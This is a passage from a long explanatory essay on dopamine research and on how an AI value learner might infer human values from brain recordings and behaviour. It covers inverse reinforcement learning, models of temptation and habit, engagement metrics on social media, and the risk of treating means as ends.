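Novelty is part of the explanation. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) found that new, neutral cues release dopamine in mice and that the response falls to baseline as the cues become familiar. But novelty can't explain why familiar cues regained their effect when they came in an unexpected order. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal for errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of value. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on rats. Suppressing their dopamine neurons at the transition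 from a reward to a cue kept them from learning how the two were related.

The standard account would still hold if new information is itself slightly rewarding because it is often useful, and Rigoli lists curiosity among the innate rewards. But this would not help a value learner, which would still observe dopamine release in response to a sound that the animal will make no effort to hear.

### Looking back from the reward

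A more radical proposal is that animals mainly learn which events come before a reward, and not which rewards follow an event. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and food follows on only 10 of those occasions, but food never comes without the tone. Looking forward from the tone, the chance of food is 10%. Looking back from the food, the tone was there every time. An animal that remembers only the backward figure can work out the forward one:

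chance that food follows the tone = chance that the tone came before the food × (number of food deliveries ÷ number of tones) = 1 × (10 ÷ 100) = 0.1

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) builds a learning model on this idea. In the model, dopamine signals that an event is a *meaningful causal target*, meaning that its causes are worth learning. Food is a target from the start, and a cue becomes one if it seems to cause food.

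Jeong and colleagues compared this model with the standard account in 11 tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The standard account predicts that the dopamine response to each drop will shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead it grew in every mouse, although they had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, a cue that no longer led to sugar kept triggering dopamine release long after the mice had stopped licking in response to it. In a third, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the sugar. The standard account predicts that this would prevent the mice from learning about the first cue, but every mouse learned about it.

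They acknowledge that some version of the temporal-difference account might still fit, because its predictions depend on how an animal divides time into situations. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) took up this point in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour led to a reward, then began to get extra rewards at other times. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the odour. When a different cue announced them, neither measure changed. In both cases, a smaller share of the rewards followed the original odour, so a model that learns by looking back from each reward to what preceded it should predict a fall in both cases. The temporal-difference rule can explain the difference if the wait between trials has its own value. Unannounced rewards raise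 that value, so the odour is a smaller improvement on waiting.

The dispute has continued. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) describes a similar test in rats, in which the causal model fitted the results better than a standard one. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. They therefore needed the same total training time even when the number of experiences varied 20-fold. A retrospective model predicts this, but the standard one needs an extra assumption to explain it.

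The newest evidence concerns how a learned proxy might be undone. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that two tones each led to sugar half the time. For one group, the first tone then sounded repeatedly without sugar, and the mice stopped responding. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. A second group had the same training, except that the second tone kept leading to sugar while the first did not. These mice relearned as slowly as if they had never heard the first tone, and 40% never relearned.

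The retrospective model explains this. Getting sugar without the tone lowers the share of sugar rewards that followed the tone, while hearing the tone without getting sugar leaves that share unchanged. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment of reward in the second kind of training, the mice kept the memory. In another group, rewards that came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding still erased the memory. That result is hard to explain with models in which the animal decides whether to keep the old memory while the tone goes unrewarded.

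If something similar happens in people, watching a bank balance grow for decades without spending it wouldn't erase its association with good things, but enjoying things that are free might. This is a big extrapolation from mice and sugar water. Still, the results suggest that a cue's effect on dopamine can depend on past experience that we couldn't infer from the animal's current behaviour or the rewards it can now expect.

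### Errors about what one does

The value-free habit rule described earlier depends on A − H, the gap between what a person does and how strongly she already tends to do it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports a dopamine signal that behaves like this gap. In the earlier example of someone who presses a button six times, the gap shrinks from 1 on the first press to 0.33 on the sixth, and it isn't affected when the rewards stop after the third.

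Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go to a port on one side after low tones and on the other after high tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The rise shrank as the movement became a predictable response to the sound. It grew again when the mice made the same movement after an unfamiliar noise, and it didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

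Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose made them increasingly likely to repeat that choice during the session, but it didn't make them spend more time where they received it. When the mice could choose freely between ports, stimulation in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, drew them to the stimulated port, while stimulation in the tail did not. So dopamine can strengthen an action without making anything attractive.

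The researchers suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may work in this way and may be how habits form. The evidence for this is mixed. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the region most associated with habits, most closely resembled errors in predicting the value of actions. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in the same part of the tail of the striatum, so even there the signal isn't only about movement.

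Dopamine may also affect what an animal does in the moment, not only what it learns. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed recordings from mice that had fully learned that an odour meant water. On trials when the odour happened to trigger more dopamine, the mice licked more before the water came (the average correlation was 0.33). They also tended to lick more just after spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no cue. These correlations could have a common cause, but suppressing dopamine neurons during the cue also reduces licking. This fits the earlier evidence that dopamine drives "wanting", and it means a dopamine peak can come before a burst of effort even when nothing valuable is available.

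### Does the brain compute values at all?

These accounts leave open whether the brain has a number for how much each thing is worth. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that it usually doesn't. They use "economic value" to mean an item's worth on a single scale that covers everything, so that a person could compare an orange with an hour of free time. Economic value in this sense is closer to a reward function than to a value function.

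They point out that people can choose without such a scale. Someone looking for a flat might compare two places by rent first, and by size only if the rents are similar. People who choose like this can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent set of values allows.

The brain recordings are also ambiguous. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more for better options, but in an early study they responded more to the same option when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Such neurons seem to reflect a comparison that has already taken place. Others may respond to which option is offered, or to how much attention it attracts. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.2 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had run it.

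They suggest that the brain may learn directly what to do. In the *actor-critic* method from computer science, an actor stores only tendencies to act, while a critic estimates how good each situation is. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then chooses as well as possible, but nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

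In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply that methods of this kind can act without value but still need it to learn. In the example, the actor can improve only because the critic computes whether things went better than expected. Fox and Loewenstein trace this need to the assumption that the agent is trying to maximise reward, which every reward-maximising method shares. Their reply seems right about learning algorithms, but it doesn't give a value learner much from which to infer a person's values, because a critic that rates whole situations needn't store a separate worth for each thing the person might choose.

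Hayden and Niv raise another difficulty that applies to any brain signal, including dopamine. Researchers identify a value signal by checking that it matches what people or animals choose. If choices and values always agree, the signal adds nothing to what researchers can learn from the choices. If they sometimes disagree, researchers need another way to measure value before they can tell whether the signal follows values or choices. So a value learner can't simply use a brain recording to correct what it has inferred from behaviour.

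### Evidence from people

Hayden and Niv review human experiments that provide some of the evidence for direct learning of actions. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option. A learned tendency would explain this, since they had got used to choosing that option and avoiding the other. They may instead have stored each option's value relative to the one it was paired with. Under either explanation, an observer who took the choice at face value would wrongly infer that people prefer losing to winning.

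In a 2011 study, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw showed people the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Brain signals that resembled prediction errors suggested that people were adjusting a relative preference between the two options rather than learning a separate value for each. But the study used fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow, not dopamine, so it is only indirect evidence about dopamine neurons.

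The drug studies described earlier manipulated dopamine itself, and they are good evidence that it affects motivation in people. But it is hard to use them to choose between the accounts, because a drug acts for hours and the accounts differ mainly about what happens in the second or so after a cue.

### What a value learner could get from a recording

Suppose an AI could measure fast changes in the saver's dopamine and saw a burst when she opened her bank statement. The conclusions it could draw would depend on which account of dopamine is correct and where in the brain it was measuring.

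| If dopamine signals | The burst suggests that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting reward | The balance was better news than she expected | Money is an end for her or a means |
| Incentive salience | The statement attracts her | She would enjoy or approve of what it attracts her to |
| Errors in predicting anything | Something on the page surprised her | She cares about it |
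| Meaningful causal targets | She has learned that a good balance comes before something important | That thing still matters to her |
| Errors in predicting actions | She did something unusual for that situation | She values anything involved |

More than one row could be true at once, since different groups of dopamine cells seem to do different jobs. None of the rows supports inferring that a person values whatever triggers dopamine release. Neutral sounds trigger it when they are new or out of order, and an unfamiliar response can trigger it whatever the outcome. Things that people value may also trigger very little release. If the saver loves her sister and sees her every Sunday, the standard account predicts hardly any dopamine burst when her sister arrives, because the visit is expected.

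A drop in dopamine is no better as a measure of what someone dislikes. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* reports that loud noise lowered dopamine in rats, but that the signal didn't track how aversive the noise was.

The AI could still measure more carefully by recording from the core of the nucleus accumbens, showing the saver her balance at unpredictable moments, and comparing her response to it with her response to equally surprising numbers unrelated to her. If seeing her own balance reliably triggered more dopamine release, this would be fair evidence that the balance had become a learned proxy. But the rats in Saunders and colleagues' experiment would probably respond the same way to a light that had never led to anything except a laser, and a patient whose medication has caused a gambling compulsion might respond that way to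 the sight of a casino.

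## What a value learner infers from behaviour shaped by learned proxies

A value learner can't read what someone values from a brain recording, so it has to rely mostly on what people do. Suppose a man's phone buzzes whenever a message arrives in one of his apps. Over several weeks, he opens the app after 80% of the buzzes. In comparable silent moments, when no message is waiting, he opens it 20% of the time. An AI that manages his phone has to decide from these two figures alone whether to leave the notifications on.

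### From percentages to utilities

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people are *noisily rational*. They choose the better option more often than the worse one, and make more mistakes when the two are close. If D is the utility of opening the app minus the utility of leaving it closed, the standard rule is

P(open) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D))

and the learner can turn it round to get

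D = ln[P(open) ÷ (1 − P(open))]

After a buzz, D is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. In silence it is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39. The learner infers that the man is better off opening the app when it buzzes and leaving it alone otherwise.

Economists have used the same rule for decades as the logit model, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But they usually attribute the randomness to things the person knows and the observer can't see. On that reading, the man isn't making a mistake when he opens the app in silence, because he may have remembered something he wanted to look up. Rawat and Rust also describe a project that used the rule to learn travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

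### Three stories about one buzz

The man's two percentages fit at least three stories about why he opens the app.

In the *message story*, he learns from the buzz that a message worth having has arrived. Opening the app takes time and attention worth 1.39 to him, and a message is worth 2.77. He therefore loses 1.39 if he opens the app without a buzz, and after a buzz he gains 2.77 − 1.39, which is 1.39 when calculated from the unrounded values.

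In the *pull story*, the messages are worth nothing to him, and opening the app is worth −1.39 whether or not it has buzzed. But the buzz has acquired incentive salience, which adds 2.77 to his tendency to open the app without making opening it any better for him. After a buzz, the value of opening the app and this added tendency sum to the same total as before.

In the *habit story*, he also dislikes opening the app, but the buzz sets off a habit 75% of the time. The other 25% of the time he decides as he would in silence, and opens it in 20% of those cases. Altogether he opens it after

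0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80

of the buzzes.

Turning off the notifications would take away something he values if the message explanation is true, but would help him if either of the others is. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't attribute his behaviour to the pull or the habit, so it would leave the notifications on and might reasonably add more. Watching him for another year wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the estimates of the 80% and the 20% more precise.

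### Experiments that tell the stories apart

The AI could learn more by arranging for the app to send only blank messages for a week and telling the man so. This is outcome devaluation applied to a phone. If he opens the app for the messages, he should go back to opening it 20% of the time, but if the pull or the habit explains his behaviour, he should stay at 80%, at least at first.

The learner could also switch off the buzz and let real messages arrive silently. It can then tell the stories apart by how often he checks in silence, but not by the drop in how often he opens the app when a message comes in, since every story predicts that drop. If a message is waiting half the time, the message story makes opening the app worth 0.5 × 2.77 − 1.39, or about 0, and he should check half the time. In the other two stories he has no reason to check more than before.

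A small payment for leaving the app closed would help isolate the habit. Suppose the payment is worth 2 to him. If he weighs it against everything else that motivates him, D after a buzz falls from 1.39 to −0.61, and he opens the app 35% of the time. A habit that ignores outcomes would still fire 75% of the time. Finally, while the messages are still blank, the AI could run the new-action test by giving him a button that only makes the phone buzz.

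| Change | Message story | Pull story | Habit story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages are blank | Opens after 20% of buzzes | 80% | 80% |
| Messages arrive silently, with one waiting half the time | Opens in 50% of silent moments | 20% | 20% |
| He gets a payment worth 2 for ignoring a buzz | Opens after 35% of buzzes | 35% | 76% |
| A new button makes the phone buzz, messages still blank | Doesn't learn to press it | Learns to press it | Doesn't learn to press it |

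Real results would be messier, partly because all three stories could be true of the same man to different degrees. A drop to 20% would be good evidence for the message story but wouldn't prove it, because a pull might also fade as soon as the messages become worthless, as the effect of food cues did in the human experiments described earlier.

Asking him would be easier, but people aren't good at recognising their own habits. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews a study in which habit and tiredness had effects of similar size on how much coffee people drank. Participants attributed their coffee drinking to tiredness far more than to habit, even when they could earn money by judging accurately. The man with the phone might therefore say he opens the app to read his messages, whichever explanation is true.

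Some errors are harder to expose. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how each one turns out, but who misperceives some of the outcomes. If a share μ of an option's outcomes are good, the share that seem good to the user is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

where u is the chance that a good outcome seems good and v is the chance that a bad one does. Suppose 40% of the man's visits to the app are worthwhile, and he always recognises these, but half of the bad visits also seem worthwhile to him. Then ν is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. If he misperceives his other options in the same way, his choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of a clear-sighted man for whom every ν is the true figure. No amount of watching could tell the two men apart.

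Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making one option fail many times in a row. This exposes confirmation bias, because a user who tends to dismiss evidence against an option he expects to be good will keep choosing it after an unbiased user has given up. The test doesn't expose a user who overlooks some good outcomes but always recognises bad ones, since he notices a run of failures as well as anyone else. It could also mislead an observer about learned proxies. A man who had come to like the buzz for its own sake would keep choosing the failing option too, and the observer would wrongly class him as biased.

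### Any values can explain any behaviour

These experiments are informative only because the learner began with a short list of possible explanations for the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what happens without such a list in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner has to infer both from behaviour alone.

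"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. This holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't solve the problem.

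One might hope to exclude strange planners by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given reward function and planner. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
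- The person hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a full description of the person's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function must reproduce that behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

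We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the message story so that the man loses by reading messages and tends to choose whichever option is worse for him, it makes the same predictions in every row of the table above and is hardly any more complicated.

People infer each other's values every day without considering the reversed story, and nobody would believe it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which values are likely. An AI would need some of these too, and couldn't get them from behaviour alone. It might get some from the rules welfare economists use to discard certain choices as mistakes.

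A weak assumption, such as that people aren't usually working against themselves, rules out the absurd cases but doesn't solve the problem that learned proxies raise. Suppose every experiment on the man supports the pull story. The learner could treat the pull of 2.77 as part of his planner, which makes it an error, and the AI should silence the phone. Or it could treat the pull as part of his reward function, which means he has come to value answering a buzz, and the AI should leave the phone on. Both versions predict the same behaviour in any experiment, and neither is absurd. The same choice came up with the rat that keeps pressing a lever for a light after its food has been spoiled.

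In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong goes further and suggests there may be no hidden fact for the learner to discover. He compares asking what someone values to asking who really won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We know all the relevant facts, and the answer depends on what we mean by winning. He thinks a procedure for learning values often defines them in a similar way, so we should ask whether the definition is a good one. In a later interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that people have pieces of values that often contradict each other, with no true essence of value underneath.

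The theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's reward function, which would be true even if that function were perfectly definite. But it does mean that the designer of a value learner has to decide how to treat a pull like the man's. A designer whose learner assumes noisy rationality has made that decision by default.

### Writing the errors into the model

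One response is to give the learner a specific account of the mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still get the person's values wrong.

Their model of temptation divides the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Unlike the discounting in ordinary reinforcement learning, this can make people change their minds as they get closer to something. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 when eaten and −10 one step later, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 6 when eaten and another 6 one step later. A woman starts nine steps from the doughnut shop and twelve from the café.

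| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/10 − 10/11 = 0.09 | 6/13 + 6/14 = 0.89 |
| At the doughnut shop, three steps from the café | 10 − 10/2 = 5 | 6/4 + 6/5 = 2.7 |

A person heads for a café but ends up eating a doughnut at a shop on the way. If she foresees this, she may take a longer route that avoids the shop. Both patterns would be odd if she simply preferred doughnuts, so they are evidence about her values as well as her impatience.

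Evans and colleagues tested a model that allows for temptation on a simulated character who twice ate at a doughnut shop and once took a roundabout route to a café. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café.

This demonstrates well that the most frequent choice needn't be the preferred one. It's weaker evidence that the model finds people's real preferences, because 54% of 50 people is close to an even split, and matching people's intuitions doesn't make the model right. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgement. Their model also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted utilities are what the person really wants, which is plausible for doughnuts.

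The model has no term for a cue's pull or for habit, but researchers have since added related errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a bonus, b, to whichever action the chooser took last time. If b were 1 for the man with the phone, opening the app on one occasion would raise D on the next silent occasion from −1.39 to −0.39, and his chance of opening it from 20% to 40%. A learner that left out b would attribute some of this repetition to liking. The subjects were language models, though, and a person's habit built up over years may depend on much more than the last action.

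In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate biases in what a person pays attention to. This is closer to incentive salience, since a cue with a strong pull also attracts attention. They demonstrated the method at scale on artificial drivers in traffic scenes recorded from real roads, so we don't yet know how well it would work on people distracted by a phone.

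An error can help a learner infer what a person values, if the learner understands the error. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a route past a hole whatever lies beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about which reward the person would prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. Similarly, if a learner knew exactly how strongly a buzz drew a man to an app, it would have good evidence of how much he disliked the app when he ignored the buzz. But the learner has to know the size of the error, and with learned proxies that size is usually uncertain.

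### Learning the errors from examples

If designers can't list every human error, perhaps a learner could work them out from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated twelve kinds of character moving around small mazes in search of rewards. Some planned rationally, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or open to temptation. Each way of planning was simulated with and without random mistakes. A neural network had to learn how the characters planned and what they wanted. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

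| How the learner treats the character's planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it first from 7,000 cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

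On average, the learner did better when it learned the character's errors than when it assumed the wrong ones. Without known rewards or an assumption that the character is fairly sensible, it recovered almost nothing useful (last row), as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Yet that same learner predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72% of the perfectly rational character's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Companies often judge a model of their users by how well it predicts what users do next, and a model can pass that test while being almost completely wrong about what users want.

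*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the number of steps people plan ahead varies with the situation. This raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. But the inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method, so the gain seems to come mainly from a better model of how people plan. Kim and colleagues say that inferring a reward still requires an assumption about planning.

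Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about learning a character's errors from data, because their neural network was a poor planner. When the character was perfectly rational, an exact planner achieved 98% and the network only about 87%. (The exact planner reached only 9% with some of the characters that made random mistakes.) Poor planning by the network has since become much less of an obstacle. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. Their network came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test.

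The method requires training examples of the same kind of behaviour that it later interprets, and someone has to label them correctly. This is easy for a robot arm, because the experimenter knows where the arm is supposed to go. To train a network on people like the saver, someone would first have to settle the disputed question of whether money is among the things such people value, then label thousands of savers accordingly. The network would then apply the labeller's answer to everyone else.

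Schwarzer and colleagues also summarise what goes wrong when a learner wrongly assumes noisy rationality. Even with unlimited data, the learner is guaranteed to find the best course of action only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The man in the pull story does not meet this condition, because he does the wrong thing after 80% of buzzes. A learned proxy therefore damages this kind of inference more than ordinary carelessness, which makes people inconsistent but does not change their most common choice.

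Researchers can't check an inferred reward function against an animal's real one, but some have compared inferences with brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of behaviour in freely exploring mice and compared them with dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum. The paper reports that behaviour alone reveals detailed features of the dopamine signal, including how much it varies. But dopamine isn't a measure of what an animal values, so a learner that matched it perfectly could still treat every learned proxy as a value.

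### What engagement tells a platform

Social media companies already run something like a value learner on a huge scale. They predict what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what would happen if such a company cared only about making its users happy. The paper compares the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

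In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that she still has a considered interest in continuing. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to see one more, whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. While she is interested, each item is worth v on average, and each item costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. On average,

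items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The company can measure the first quantity but not the second. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
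| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of her sessions. One also doubles what she gets out of them, while the other leaves her with nothing, and the company can't tell which is which by looking at session length. In the last row, she foresees that a visit would do her more harm than good and stops coming. A company that had been making its content steadily more moreish would have seen her sessions get longer until she suddenly quit.

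Moreish content need not be bad, since people may also get more out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in such cases engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. They treat the considered self's preferences as the real ones, which is again a normative assumption. They also assume that this considered self decides whether to visit, so a company could learn something from how often people come back. That is less promising for the man with the phone, because if the pull story is true, the buzz affects his decision to open the app.

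The model doesn't show how often any of this happens. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

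Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred those from the chronological list, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and, among political tweets, more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. So people's behaviour differed from their stated preferences, though mainly for political tweets and not by much.

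Milli and colleagues ran a large, preregistered study, but they measured each user at only one moment, and people who agree to install a browser extension for a survey may not be typical. The study also doesn't show that learned proxies caused the gap. Angry posts might hold people's attention even if reading them was never rewarded, and people may understate how much they enjoy a political fight.

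Another approach is to see what happens when people stop using social media. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments, including one that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2022, in which researchers induced people to stay off it. Those people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This counts against the idea that time spent on a platform measures how happy it makes people. But people might value keeping up with friends or the news even if it doesn't make them happier, in which case these experiments wouldn't measure everything they gave up.

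Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed. If not, a value learner that trusted people's answers over their clicks would have to decide how to treat a wish to hear mainly from one's own side, which people may also have learned from years of approval.

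## The case for looking through proxies to the underlying reward

A value learner that can't fully trust people's clicks or stated wishes could try to find out what taught them to want what they click on or ask for. For the saver, it would consider the food, safety and company that money once helped her get, rather than her bank balance.

The argument for looking through proxies is that much of what we value is accidental. If the saver had grown up among herders who used no money, the same worries might have led her to build up a herd instead. But she would have found food, warmth and company rewarding in either place. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) describes a person's innate reward function as their most fundamental values, in the sense that they learned their other values from it. So if an AI should serve people's most fundamental values, it should aim at innate reward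 and treat money as one way of getting it.

The conditioning experiments support the claim about origins fairly well, although Rigoli thinks people can also pick up ends by imitation. It's much less clear why an AI should serve whatever came first. A woman who took up the violin because a teacher praised her may now love the music, and she wouldn't want an AI to find her an easier source of praise instead. Our friends and native language are accidents of circumstance too. Innate rewards themselves came from natural selection, and as Soares pointed out, people don't feel bound to serve it.

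A better version of the argument treats learned values as estimates. The tone's value of 4.88 was an estimate of the food to come, and it became wrong when the food was spoiled. If the saver's attachment to her balance is an estimate of the good that money will do her, an AI that protects the balance may be relying on a wrong estimate.

Knowing what lies behind a proxy would also help an AI in situations where it has never seen the person choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, and proposes that an AI should infer some of a person's values from that person's other values. An AI couldn't tell from the saver's past transfers alone what she would do if the state guaranteed her an income for life, but it could make a good guess if it knew she had saved for safety.

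### When an AI mistakes a means for an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund et al. prove that this seemingly minor mistake, confusing one case with the other, can lead to the worst possible outcome.

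Their proof uses a model with three situations, which we can adapt to the saver in her twenties. An ordinary week is worth 0 to her, a week of overtime is worth −1, and the holiday that a week of overtime pays for is worth 100. After each holiday, an average of 100 ordinary weeks pass before overtime is available again. She can also stay on overtime for as long as she likes, but then she never takes the holiday.

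A week of overtime has a value about 97 higher than that of an ordinary week, because a holiday can follow immediately. If the AI's record of her rewards is contaminated by these values, in a mixture of 94% reward and 6% value, the AI rates a week of overtime at about 4.9 instead of −1.

| Plan | True average per week | Average according to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Take the holiday after each week of overtime | 0.97 | 1.03 |
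| Stay on overtime forever | −1 | 4.9 |

The AI would keep her on overtime for life, which is the worst plan available. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 2% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough.

Common methods make this kind of mixing likely. In one, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they choose the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch will lead. If each stretch covers a single step, the learner learns the person's value function instead of their reward function, even with unlimited data.

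This is a strong reason to separate means from ends, but a weaker one to aim at innate reward, because the proof takes a person's ends as given, whether or not they are innate. If the saver now wants money for its own sake, money belongs in her true reward function, and an AI is right to include it there.

The danger also depends on the environment. It arises when the best outcomes are rare and the means to them are always available. This is true of money, since a balance can always be larger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that people, too, tend to maximise a proxy once it becomes their main objective. The saver who refuses to take the trips her money could buy looks a lot like the AI that plans endless overtime.

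### Would a high-reward life be a good one?

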